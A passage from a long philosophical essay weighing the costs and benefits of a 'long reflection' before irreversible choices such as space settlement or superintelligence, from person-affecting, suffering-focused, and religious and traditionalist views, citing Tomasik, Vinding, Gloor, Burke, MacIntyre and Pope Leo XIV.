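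People who fear that their values are fading have another reason to dislike delay. Suppose a tradition loses a tenth of its influence each century because fewer children learn it, not because anyone refutes it. It would keep about 35 percent of its influence after 1,000 years and less than 0.003 percent after 10,000. If its followers have real power today, they should want the important decisions made soon. A tiny movement has less to lose from waiting, because it couldn't decide much now anyway, and a growing one may gain.

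The table compares the losses if everything of value has to wait until reflection is over.

| View | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian: share of a billion years of value lost | 0.000001% | 0.00001% | 0.001% |
| Person-affecting: share of people alive today who die first | about 8% | nearly all | all |
| Time preference of 3% a year: share of value lost | 26% | 95% | practically all |
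| Fading tradition: share of its influence lost | 1% | 10% | over 99.99% |

The person-affecting row assumes that superintelligence would have saved all of these people, so it shows the highest possible cost.

People who think a present injustice is urgent have a complaint that doesn't fit in the table, because the victims of a delay are rarely the people who benefit from the extra thought. A campaigner might be 95 percent sure that factory farming is a grave wrong. Ten years of deliberation before a ban might reveal that the campaigner was mistaken, but in the far likelier case that they are right, it means ten more years of factory farming. Legislators can repeal a mistaken ban, but nobody can undo what happened to the animals. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to ban factory farming early, even for people who want to delay space settlement, as some who prioritize preventing suffering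 do.

Most defenders of a long reflection could agree, since they want to postpone irreversible steps, not reforms. But they usually assume that the world's urgent problems will be under control by the time reflection begins. In a comment on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Lukas Gloor points out that much altruistic dedication comes from a kind of desperation about the state of the world. People who form their values with no factory farms to close and nobody to lift out of poverty may therefore be less likely to build their lives around a cause. Gloor considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but a campaigner who wants successors might well consider it a loss.

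### How long reflection has to take

Reflection is much less bad on these views if AI can make it quick. In 2018 MacAskill talked about 10,000 years of reflection, but in his essay on viatopia he allows that superintelligence could make the process fairly short in calendar time. Torges (2026) reports in *How long is the long reflection?* that thinkers in the field now take seriously the idea that reflection might last only weeks or months. They reason that if AI can compress a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it can compress reflection as well. With that tenfold speedup, a thousand years of reflection would still take a century, and nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended. With a thousandfold speedup, it would take one year.

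Torges objects that "reflection" covers two processes, learning and becoming, and that AI can greatly speed up only learning. Learning means acquiring more accurate beliefs, and superintelligent systems could produce evidence and arguments very quickly. People would need longer to understand the results, though they could choose to defer to the AI immediately, and Torges expects many to do so. Becoming means changing what one values and how one makes decisions, which he thinks requires experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

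Suppose an AI simulates you many times and reports that you would want to maximize a particular crystalline structure if you reflected for long enough. You still don't care about the crystals, because you haven't done the reflection that would have changed your mind. Since different ways of reflecting can lead to different values, the AI can't tell you which simulation to trust. You could hand the decision to an AI, but you would first have to choose between one that follows your present values and one that follows the values you might develop.

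Moral realism only partly removes the difficulty. If there are moral facts, AI may help people discover them much sooner, but people must still care enough to act on them. Torges points out that the facts may at first seem alien or abhorrent. He thinks AI can help people grow morally, as a friend, teacher or coach does, by encouraging and warning them while they make their own choices.

This is a good reason not to replace reflection with a forecast of someone's idealized values, but it is less convincing as an estimate of how long reflection must take. Grief, parenthood and religious conversion can change a person's values within months. A digital mind running a hundred times faster than a brain could have ten years of experience in about five weeks, although reflection was supposed to come before steps like turning people into digital minds.

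If Torges is roughly right and becoming takes 30 years, nearly 1.9 billion people will die at the present rate while society finishes reflecting before it builds superintelligence. If superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of preventing those deaths, waiting would result in more than 900 million additional deaths in expectation. The people who die also never finish becoming, so even their idealized values are a reason against the delay.

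### Whether a pause would end

How bad a pause would be also depends on whether people can end it. Hanson argues that many small choices, made separately but in similar ways, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it would amount to world government. People living under that government would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

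Ord, whom Hanson quotes at length, hoped to avoid this with the bare minimum of binding international rules, and has said he never meant a general ban on new technology. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* likewise suggested that society could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another replied that reversibility always depends on how much people would sacrifice to undo a change. If any sacrifice is acceptable, then perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible, and the rule forbids almost nothing.

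Others in the discussion thought that people might tolerate a static world quite well, since human technology barely changed for tens of thousands of years. That makes a long pause easier to imagine, but it also gives more reason for Hanson's fear that the pause would never end. One commenter accepted this possibility and still preferred an endless reflection to extinction, or to economic pressures that change human values beyond recognition. Hanson would prefer an unregulated economy of brain emulations (software copies of human minds). They disagree partly about values, because Hanson finds much to value in such a future and his critics mostly don't.

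Shorter pauses carry some of the same dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways that a pause on AI could backfire. It might come too early, so that nobody agrees to a second one when it would help. An exemption for national security might move AI development into the military. A temporary ban might become permanent by default, with a powerful enforcement agency to maintain it. On a person-affecting view, a permanent ban is close to the worst outcome, because people suffer the losses from delay and never receive the benefit.

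Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests a more gradual approach, in which a short period of reflection extends into a longer one, so nobody would have to commit to 10,000 years at the start. But the essay also describes how short periods of entrenchment can extend into longer ones, and people living through such a period may find it hard to tell which is happening.

### Whether people would think well during a pause

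Time spent waiting is wasted if people reason badly, and the pseudonymous writer Larks expects them to do so in a society without the pressures of war and commerce. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* illustrates this by comparing universities with businesses. An academic's career depends on the opinion of colleagues, who lose little if they hire or publish unfairly, whereas a firm that hires badly loses money. A rule against lying, which MacAskill supports, would not help much, because the damage usually comes from subtler habits, such as rerunning an analysis until it gives the expected answer. Larks also mentions Japan's long isolation, which produced no great advance that Larks knows of.

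One reply is that competition teaches people how to achieve their goals but not which goals they ought to have. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* responds that open-mindedness and careful logic carry over from engineering to ethics. They may, but competition also rewarded the slave trade and factory farming, and it gave the people who profited a motive to defend them. Gloor's comment gives both sides some support, suggesting that people who no longer compete for status might reason more honestly, but might also adopt values so detached from ordinary life that nobody could live by them.

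Larks concludes that humanity should reflect while it grows and settles space, not beforehand. Economic growth is easy to combine with reflection, but space settlement is harder because a group that has left for another star can't easily be persuaded to come back.

### Reflecting during development

Most of the drawbacks of waiting in this section arise when reflection replaces development. If medical research, trade and social reform continue while people think, and only a few irreversible decisions have to wait, sick people still get treatment and the campaigner can still get factory farms banned. Larks's objection is also much weaker in that case, because firms and engineers still have to get their facts right. Waiting is still bad for people who are impatient to settle space or whose traditions are dying out.

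Development is sometimes hard to separate from irreversible decisions. A commenter under Hanson's essay thought humanity might need a long reflection before it makes people immortal, and proposed a lifespan of 10,000 years as a first step. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubted that any government could fund research on Alzheimer's and then forbid treatments that extend life beyond 120.

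Superintelligence is the hardest case, because the same system might cure aging and lock in one set of values. Waiting would be easier if narrower AI or ordinary medicine produced the treatments first. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

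## Suffering-focused views

A suffering-focused view prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. People who hold such a view usually don't mind waiting to settle space, but they worry about what a reflective civilization would do afterward. It would probably be kinder than a careless civilization, but it might also be much larger, and it might conclude that enough happiness justifies some misery.

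People with suffering-focused views worry mainly about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. The closest precedent is factory farming. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year in the 1970s and about 70 billion by 2020, according to *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which Anthony DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches s-risks. Human welfare plausibly improved over the same period, so progress for those in charge doesn't guarantee progress for everyone else.

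### Strong and weak versions

According to strong negative utilitarianism, only suffering matters. A universe without minds is then as good as a universe can be, and even the wisest civilization can only match it.

Few people find this intuitive, but Magnus Vinding (2023) argues for part of it in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*. He used to be a classical utilitarian who thought it tragic when happy people never come to exist. He reasoned that death is bad because it means less conscious life, so failing to create a happy life must be bad for the same reason. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and thwarted plans it involves. On this view, someone who never exists has no plans to thwart, so nobody loses anything if few people come to exist in the future.

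Weak negative utilitarianism counts happiness but gives suffering more weight, so its verdict on a future depends on that weight and on the ratio of happiness to suffering. In Reducing Suffering's *Is my suffering focus a bias*, Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, finds it plausible that space settlement would produce 10 to 100 times as much happiness as suffering. If the true figure is 30, settlement would be good on balance for someone who gives suffering five times the weight of happiness, but bad for someone who gives it a thousand times the weight. Lukas Gloor, who has written at length about what such views recommend, thinks that a weight of somewhere between 100 and 1,000 on extreme suffering is enough to make preventing bad futures the priority in practice. He is also more pessimistic than Tomasik about what the future will contain, and guesses that a near-ideal future in space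 is about 40 times less likely than one with far less happiness.

Pluralist views give suffering great weight alongside other concerns, such as respect for other people's goals. Suppose a vast civilization gives 99 percent of its members wonderful lives and leaves the other 1 percent in constant misery. A classical utilitarian might rank this close to paradise. According to Gloor, someone with a mildly suffering-focused view would rank it about level with the world continuing as it is today, and someone with a strongly suffering-focused view would rank it much lower. Pluralists can therefore want humanity to survive and flourish while still giving s-risks a high priority. A strong negative utilitarian would need a different reason to want humanity to survive and flourish.

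### How reflection could reduce suffering

Much of the suffering in history came from people who did not want to cause it but did not care enough to stop. DiGiovanni gives slavery as an example and fears that future societies could treat digital minds the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible future in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions because that is efficient. Scientists might also run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain.

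Reflection could help here by widening the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously. Jacy Reese Anthis argues in *Moral Circle Expansion* (2021) that extending this circle to all sentient beings, if possible, should be a priority because so many are harmed when they lack moral consideration. Gloor points out that even a modest concern for suffering would lead a powerful civilization to run fewer simulations, make them less detailed, or accept slightly less efficient machines.

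Careful thought might also reduce deliberate cruelty by weakening the common belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. DiGiovanni worries about a dictator with that belief and advanced technology. Better habits of compromise would also make large wars less likely, including wars between AI systems, in which each side may cause suffering as a tactic even though neither wants it.

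Reflection could also reveal suffering that nobody had noticed. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a chance of perhaps 10 percent that, after enough thought, he would see suffering in significant portions of the physical universe. Most people would presumably agree to redesign the processes responsible if they could do so without giving up much else.

In the same essay, Tomasik considers coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. People could then consider every argument philosophers have made and many they haven't. They could even experience extreme suffering under controlled conditions to judge how bad it is. If preventing suffering was the most compelling moral aim, others would see that.

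He cautions that what persuades his idealized self may not persuade other people's, so people could still disagree after all that thought. He also thinks the scenario is unlikely, because those who take control of the future will probably be those who are best at exerting power, and they may ignore everyone else's wishes. But he sees no better alternative to this kind of compromise, because if he pushed only for his own values, others would push for theirs and everyone could expect to do worse.

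### How it could increase suffering

A society that avoids catastrophe and keeps its options open is more likely to survive long enough to settle space. Tomasik estimates a 70 percent chance that settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside happiness and possible compromises. His main reason is scale. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a civilization that captured the rest could run vastly more minds. If there were a billion times as many minds and each suffered a millionth as much on average, total suffering would still be a thousand times greater.

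Settlers could also relieve suffering, for instance by rescuing wild animals on other planets. Tomasik doubts that this would make up for the harm. Nobody has found any such animals, environmentalists might oppose interfering with them, and it is easier to spread life than to look after it.

The strongest argument for expansion on a suffering-focused view is that somebody worse might settle the same region. In one of Tomasik's examples, settlement by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering and settlement guided by human values causes 0.5. But there is a 50 percent chance that competition or a rogue AI displaces human values, in which case settlement from Earth also causes 1 unit. Settlement from Earth therefore causes 0.75 units on average, and it reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 percent. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident.

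It is less clear how much a program of reflection would add to the chance of expansion. Gloor thinks most nuclear or biological catastrophes would only delay space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild, and he estimates that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement 10 to 20 percent more likely. The civilization that rebuilt might also have worse values than ours. He considers the overall effect of prevention bad on suffering-focused views, but with little confidence. Reflection could easily have a larger effect on what people decide to do in space than on whether they settle it.

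Deliberation might lead to a view that permits suffering for the sake of larger goods, as many popular views already do. Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018) shows how much suffering even a seemingly strict view can allow. Suppose that people accept one day of the worst suffering only in return for ten years of sublime happiness, and that 10^30 beings live for a century each, or 10^32 years in total. One day in ten years is about 1 part in 3,650, so the rule permits about 2.7 × 10^28 years of the worst suffering. If people demand 10^15 times as much happiness, it still permits about 27 trillion years.

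The same essay argues that the moral circle can grow in ways that do harm. People who care about wild animals usually want to preserve their habitats, where many of the animals suffer badly. People who care about digital minds may want to create as many happy ones as possible, which risks creating miserable ones too. Some classical utilitarians include farm animals in their moral circle and still approve of raising them for food if their lives are good on balance. A society that cared less about these beings might create fewer of them.

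Vinding considers widening the moral circle quite beneficial in expectation, but less reliable than spreading concern for suffering, and he would prefer to do both. Deep concern for suffering does little for beings outside the circle, and beings inside it can still suffer terribly if others think other goals justify it. For someone with his priorities, the value of moral reflection therefore depends on whether it changes the size of people's moral circle or the depth of their concern for suffering.

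### Near misses

Values that are almost right can lead to worse outcomes than values that have nothing to do with ours. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips is indifferent to whether anyone feels anything, although it might still create suffering minds as workers or test subjects. An AI whose goal is to create as many happy minds as possible, but which misunderstands happiness, could fill the universe with miserable ones. DiGiovanni cites a harmless example in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could.

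Reflection might increase this danger if it leads people to build AI that cares intensely about sentient life. It might also lead them to define suffering for the AI too early, before they have considered, for example, whether digital minds as simple as insects can suffer. But near misses happen when people implement values badly or too soon, so they are mostly a reason to delay lock-in. Gloor similarly doesn't want early AI systems to attempt a complete specification of human values, and he favors systems that people can correct, because these allow more time to notice a mistake.

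In a forum discussion with Wei Dai, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a broader claim, that almost all s-risks arise because some civilizations hate suffering. For example, threatening to cause suffering works only on those who want to prevent it. If he is right, someone who cares only about suffering can't assume that humanity's civilization after reflection would be better than a random one, and has reason to want fewer advanced civilizations of either kind.

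Dai thought it just as plausible that civilizations that hate suffering reduce the total amount of it. He preferred to keep humanity going until people understand decision theory and ethics well enough to answer the question. A well-designed AI could then take its time considering it and, if necessary, decide not to make humanity into that kind of civilization. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, but he didn't think the argument worked for someone committed to a suffering-focused view.

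Christiano's "almost all" seems too strong. Slavery and factory farming required only indifference, and so would many of the future cases DiGiovanni describes. But a weaker claim would still undermine the literal version of the case for reflection, because a more compassionate civilization isn't necessarily safer if hatred of suffering causes even a large minority of s-risks.

### When the verdict changes

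An example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that without reflection, civilization has a 50 percent chance of expanding into space, which would create 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. If it reflects and then expands, it creates 2,000 units of happiness and 70 of suffering. If it stays on Earth, with or without reflection, both amounts are too small to matter. Let q be the chance that reflection ends in a decision to expand.

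Expected suffering is 50 units without reflection and 70 × q with it. Reflection therefore reduces expected suffering if q is below about 71 percent and increases it if q is higher. The table gives the expected value of each option on four views.

| View | No reflection | Reflection, q = 50% | Reflection, q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only suffering counts | −50 | −35 | −66.5 |
| Suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness | −4,500 | −2,500 | −4,750 |
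| Suffering counts 20 times as much | −500 | +300 | +570 |
| Suffering counts 5 times as much | +250 | +825 | +1,567.5 |

Reflection switches between being an improvement and being a loss when q is 71 percent on the first view and 90 percent on the second. On the third, it is an improvement whatever q is. On the fourth, it is a loss only if q is below about 15 percent, because a civilization that stays at home then gives up too much happiness.

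A strong negative utilitarian who expects expansion after almost any deliberation should still favor reflection if it makes expansion much less cruel. If a reflective civilization in space caused fewer than 50 units of suffering, reflection would be better even at q = 100 percent. Tomasik and Vinding give good reasons to expect q to be high, since most people want more life and happiness. It is much harder to estimate how much reflection would reduce the suffering from expansion, and whether reflection is better depends on that as much as on q.

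### Settling values now or later

People who fear bad futures also have a practical reason to distrust a program that postpones moral questions. In another forum exchange with Christiano, Gloor explained that people sympathetic to suffering-focused ethics benefit when others think about their own values now, at least roughly enough to decide whether to prioritize preventing s-risks. By contrast, general caution about population ethics and work toward a world where people can deliberate safely benefit those who think good futures have about as much at stake as bad ones.

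Putting off moral decisions therefore suits people who want a flourishing future better than people who want to prevent a disaster. The first group loses little by deciding later what that future should contain, as long as humanity reaches it, but a disaster has to be prevented before it happens. As the critics of option value pointed out, the thoughtful descendants who could use the extra time are also not the ones most likely to cause a disaster.

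In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* (2022), Vinding is similarly doubtful about the long reflection. He shares Hanson's worry about the limits it would place on people, and he expects civilization to follow its immediate interests instead. Even if humanity arranged it, people might never agree, or malevolent people might take over the process. Trying to bring it about also takes effort away from avoiding the worst outcomes.

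He wants people to reflect much more, and soon. He suggests that someone planning a 40-year career of improving the world should spend 7.5 percent of it on reflection: a year on fundamental values, another on choosing a cause and a third on how best to advance it. He most wants people to ask whether anything can outweigh extreme suffering, a question he says surprisingly few of them seriously consider. An advocate who hopes for a particular answer has an obvious interest in raising the question, but people who want to postpone it also have an interest in how it is answered.

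Tomasik is warier of reflection on his own values. Carl Shulman, a researcher who disagrees with him, has argued that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal loses more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating. Artificial minds need not have this imbalance. Shulman expects that Tomasik would give more weight to happiness if he could experience both extremes.

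Tomasik would refuse a million years of extreme happiness if it came with an hour of equally extreme suffering. He accepts in the Reducing Suffering essay that experiencing such happiness might well change his mind, but he doesn't see why he should want it to. Intense happiness partly consists of a strong desire for the experience to continue, so feeling it would change his motivation as well as inform him, just as experiencing extreme patriotism might make him more patriotic. He welcomes better facts and most philosophical arguments, but he compares his values to a glass vase that could easily break on a long journey.

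An anti-realist can consistently hold this position, and it means that some forms of reflection are bad by his present standards even if he would be glad of them afterwards. But if anyone may dismiss an unwelcome change of mind as value drift, a person who happens to care little about animals can do the same when someone shows them a factory farm.

### Why many of them support reflection anyway

Tomasik nevertheless recommends promoting moral reflection, philosophical wisdom, altruism and compromise, for two reasons. First, he might be wrong about the facts, since he estimates about a 30 percent chance that space settlement would reduce suffering overall. Second, he expects that somebody will develop the technology to settle space whatever its critics do, and that whoever develops it will end up with most of the world's power. He thinks people who want to prevent suffering have only a tiny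 chance of stopping the developers, but a much better chance of persuading them to take precautions. He would let others spread through space in return for, say, a promise not to create suffering simulations or spread wildlife.

Open opposition could also backfire. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and Tomasik fears that a hostile campaign would discredit the cause, as the Unabomber discredited critics of technology. Gloor likewise advises people with suffering-focused views not to increase the risk of extinction, and to try to prevent s-risks in ways that others can support.

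Moral uncertainty gives some people with suffering-focused views a further reason to value reflection. Gloor is fairly settled on population ethics but much less sure which beings matter morally, so he has something to learn from reflection on that question. He also describes a rule that would make cooperation easier. People would estimate which moral views humanity would hold after long reflection, then support projects that are good on all the common ones, weighting each view by how many people would end up holding it. People who were truly uncertain would then have no motive to seek an advantage for their current view. But the rule is fair only if everyone knows what the different views imply in practice and has a reasonable idea of where reflection leads, because otherwise it favors whichever side predicts more support for its own view.

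The argument from uncertainty shows that reflection can be good for a person who gives some credence to other views, and the argument from cooperation shows that supporting reflection can be a good bargain. Neither shows that reflection is good by the standards of strong negative utilitarianism itself, and a bargain can fail. Tomasik takes his model from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best over time if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never cheated first, but they did retaliate. Tomasik says that opponents of space settlement should likewise stop cooperating with its advocates if the advocates show no concern for suffering, and resume once they do.

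## Religious, traditionalist and communitarian views

Tomasik worries that long reflection would damage his own values. Many religious believers and traditionalists worry about values they regard as entrusted to them by God or earlier generations, which they feel bound to pass on. Some think people already have the truth, some think customs contain knowledge that arguments don't capture, and some deny that neutral reflection exists. A person can hold any one of these objections without the others.

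### Truths already given

Catholics, Orthodox Jews and most Muslims believe that God has revealed how people should live. In *Dei Verbum* (1965), the Second Vatican Council taught that Christians should expect no new public revelation before Christ returns, and that the Church's teaching office serves the word of God and does not stand above it. Muslims regard Muhammad as the last prophet. For these believers, many of the most important moral questions already have answers. Careful thought may help people understand those answers, but people who treat the questions as open may stop believing the answers.

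People who think highly of reason can also make this objection. Thomas Aquinas thought that reason alone could discover much about God and morality. But at the start of the *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that if people had to rely on reason for truths about God, only a few would find them, after a long time and mixed with many errors. His argument applies directly to a long reflection, because people who need the truth to live well can't wait for philosophers to finish.

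Suppose a believer is 95 percent sure that a teaching is true. Suppose also that reflection is certain to lead people to reject the teaching if it is false, but has a 20 percent chance of leading them to reject it if it is true. People then have a 95 percent chance of ending up with the right view without reflection and an 81 percent chance with it. Reflection improves their chances only if it would lead them to reject a true teaching less than about 5 percent of the time.

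A defender of reflection might reply that honest inquiry should lead people back to a teaching if it is true. Catholics can partly agree, since they hold that reason can discover much of morality. The reply is less convincing for duties that depend on revelation, such as fasting during Ramadan. Many Christians also believe that sin distorts judgment, so reflection may only make clever people better at excusing themselves.

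### Knowledge in inherited practice

Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) gives a different reason for caution, which is that each person's private stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. Michael Oakeshott argued in "Rationalism in Politics" (1947) that books and arguments can't replace this inheritance. A cookbook can contain rules and quantities, but a cook also needs skill that apprentices learn only by working beside someone who has it.

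The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that customs can contain useful knowledge because of how they spread. Groups follow different rules about property, family and honesty. Those with useful rules grow, and others imitate them, even if nobody knows why the rules work. On this account, a society that drops every custom it can't justify loses that knowledge.

In Bali, for example, a network of water temples coordinated for centuries when rice farmers planted and irrigated. In the 1970s, government advisers urged farmers to plant new varieties as often as possible, and many farmers abandoned the temple schedules. Pests multiplied and water ran short. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer later built a computer model of the system. Pests starve when neighboring fields lie fallow together, but fields planted together all need water at once, and the model showed that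 the temple schedules struck a good balance between the two problems.

The case supports Burke, but it also shows that explicit analysis can sometimes recover the knowledge contained in a custom, though here the analysis came after the damage.

Hayek's argument has a gap, because the rules that help a group grow may be terrible for some of its members. Slavery and foot-binding lasted for centuries. Traditionalists can accept this and still prefer gradual reform, as Burke did. He thought a state needed some means of change to preserve itself. People who share his outlook have good reason to delay value lock-in, because they distrust any plan that one generation makes for all later ones, even if that generation has reflected for 10,000 years.

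### Reasoning inside a tradition

Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that people always reason inside some tradition, which supplies their standards for a good argument as well as their conclusions. In his account, liberalism began as an attempt to escape tradition and became a tradition itself, with its own authorities and assumptions. One assumption is that moral views are preferences that individuals bring to a debate, to be weighed through a fair procedure.

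Michael Sandel's *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) objects to the picture of the person behind that procedure. Liberals often imagine someone who can step back from every attachment and decide which to keep. Sandel argues that some attachments, such as belonging to a family or a people, partly make us who we are, so we discover them more than we choose them.

An Amish woman who asks an AI adviser whether to leave her community might find it strange to be asked how much she values independence, family and faith. She was taught that a good life consists of giving up her own will, and the adviser is asking her to consult it. MacAskill's hope that migration will show which societies are better raises the same difficulty, because it relies on the disputed assumption that individual choice is evidence of what is good.

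MacIntyre thinks a tradition can run into problems that it can't solve by its own standards, and that a rival may solve them and also explain why the first tradition failed. Members of the first tradition then have reason to change their minds, so MacIntyre is not a relativist. To make such comparisons, people have to learn a rival tradition from the inside, almost as they learned their first language. MacIntyre can therefore welcome serious argument between traditions while denying that anyone can judge it from outside all traditions.

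His objection is much weaker against better collective epistemics. Catholics, Confucians and liberals may disagree about whether a treaty is just, but they can all check whether a rumor about its contents is true.

### How traditions reflect

Religious traditions have their own disciplined ways of reflecting. In 1845, the year he became a Catholic, the English theologian John Henry Newman published *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*, which proposed seven tests for telling a genuine development of doctrine from a corruption. For example, a genuine development keeps the same principles, follows logically from what came before, and protects earlier teaching instead of contradicting it.

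The Catholic Catechism of 1992 allowed the death penalty in cases of extreme gravity, but in 2018 Pope Francis changed the text to call it inadmissible. The Vatican's doctrinal office defended the change as a development, arguing that even serious criminals keep their dignity and that modern prisons can protect the public without executions. Some Catholic scholars thought the change contradicted centuries of teaching. Both sides can argue using Newman's tests, but the tests don't automatically settle the dispute.

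In Islamic law, ijtihad is the effort of a qualified scholar to find a ruling that the Quran and the reports of the Prophet's words and actions do not state outright. One common method is analogy. For example, the Quran forbids wine, and a jurist who concludes that the reason is intoxication extends the ban to drugs that the Quran never mentions. Jurists generally don't use ijtihad to overturn a text whose authority and meaning are both certain.

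Rabbinic argument leaves even more room for disagreement. In a story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer works miracles to support his ruling about an oven, and a voice from heaven takes his side. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. The Mishnah, an earlier collection of Jewish law compiled some 1,800 years ago, also preserves minority opinions, and one of its explanations is that a later court may want to rely on them.

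Members of each tradition accept certain sources, train people to interpret them, and let conclusions change within limits. They can sincerely want more reflection of this kind and still oppose a process that could revise the sources themselves.

### Whether thinking weakens faith

Some believers may fear that careful thinking weakens faith regardless of which arguments a person considers. The psychologists Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan seemed to confirm this in 2012, when they reported four experiments in which encouraging analytic thinking reduced religious belief. In one, 57 people looked at pictures of either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 41 after *The Thinker* and 62 after the discus thrower.

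Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated this experiment with 941 people at three colleges and online. They found almost no difference, and at a Lutheran university people who saw *The Thinker* reported more belief. Larger studies had also found that the techniques used in the 2012 experiments don't make people more analytic, so the original results are weak evidence about how thinking affects faith. Yilmaz and Isler (2019), in *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers*, found in another experiment that reflection increased belief overall, because it mainly made non-believers doubt their position.

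People who do well on tests of analytic thinking tend to have slightly less religious belief. *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, a 2016 analysis of 35 studies with over 15,000 participants, found only two notable exceptions. Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, gave 7,771 students three trick questions. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10.

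Each additional correct answer was associated with about four points less belief in God on the 100-point scale. The correlation was −0.13, so test scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in belief. Students who answered the trick questions before rating their belief did not report clearly less belief than students who answered them afterwards, so Ghasemi and colleagues don't conclude that reflection causes disbelief. Earlier studies differed on where the pattern is missing. One did not find it in Britain and other fairly secular countries, and another did not find it in Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

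Upbringing and living conditions may matter more. According to *The amoral atheist*, a study of religious disbelief in different countries, children are more likely to accept a religion when they see adults make sacrifices for it, such as performing demanding rituals. It also notes that belief is stronger in countries with high child mortality, poverty and instability.

Trends in the World Values Survey fit this explanation fairly well. Its founder, Ronald Inglehart, reported in "Giving Up on God" (2020) that 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007, but 43 of the 49 became less religious between 2007 and 2019. He attributed much of this decline to falling child mortality, which let societies relax religious norms that encouraged large families. A sudden improvement in people's reasoning is a much less likely explanation.

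Nobody has tested how years of moral reflection affect faith, and short reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem are a poor substitute. But the evidence suggests that a brief period of hard thinking threatens faith less than the wealth and safety that are supposed to accompany a long reflection. If those conditions make faith fade over a few generations, religious traditions could lose most of their influence even if nobody refutes their beliefs.

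### What they would accept from AI

Pope Leo XIV described what the Catholic Church would accept in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, about AI and human dignity. In paragraph 107, he wants people to discuss the ethical frameworks behind AI openly and hold them to shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he warns, those who control AI will impose their own moral vision on everyone else. Umbrello, a philosopher at the University of Turin, quotes this paragraph in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* (2026). He takes it to mean that giving AI good values is necessary but would not be enough even if it worked perfectly, because the public would have had no say in choosing those values.

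This is a call for more moral deliberation. In his speech presenting the encyclical (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026), Leo XIV also accepted an invitation from Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic to "listen and to speak" together. But Leo doesn't think every question is open. *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, an article from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes him as saying that theology must be involved because ethics depends on an account of what a human being is.

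In October 2026, Leo XIV spoke to AI scientists at a Vatican meeting that, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, the Future of Life Institute had helped to organize. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that humanity already knows many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but urgently needs institutions that can put them into practice, with independent oversight and remedies for people who suffer harm. Ord and MacAskill worry that people may be badly wrong about what matters, while Leo worries more that people won't act on what they know. Both concerns can justify similar institutions, but they lead to different priorities for spending limited time and money.

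Leo also insisted that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human control. Quoting the encyclical, he said that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from the inside what love or responsibility means. On this view, a Catholic could use AI to search centuries of theology or find a contradiction in an argument, but could not treat it as a moral authority. MacAskill's early plan is similar, but he wanted people to keep the final judgment "at least at first", whereas Leo's reasons would still apply to a much more capable machine.

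A follower of Burke might welcome AI that predicts the effects of a reform, since a model like Lansing's would have been far more useful to Balinese farmers before the new planting policy than after it. They would still want small trials, and would reject an adviser that treated every unexplained custom as a mistake. A follower of MacIntyre might want an adviser that knows one tradition thoroughly, argues by its standards and says openly which tradition it is using. They would consider an adviser that falsely appears neutral the worst kind.

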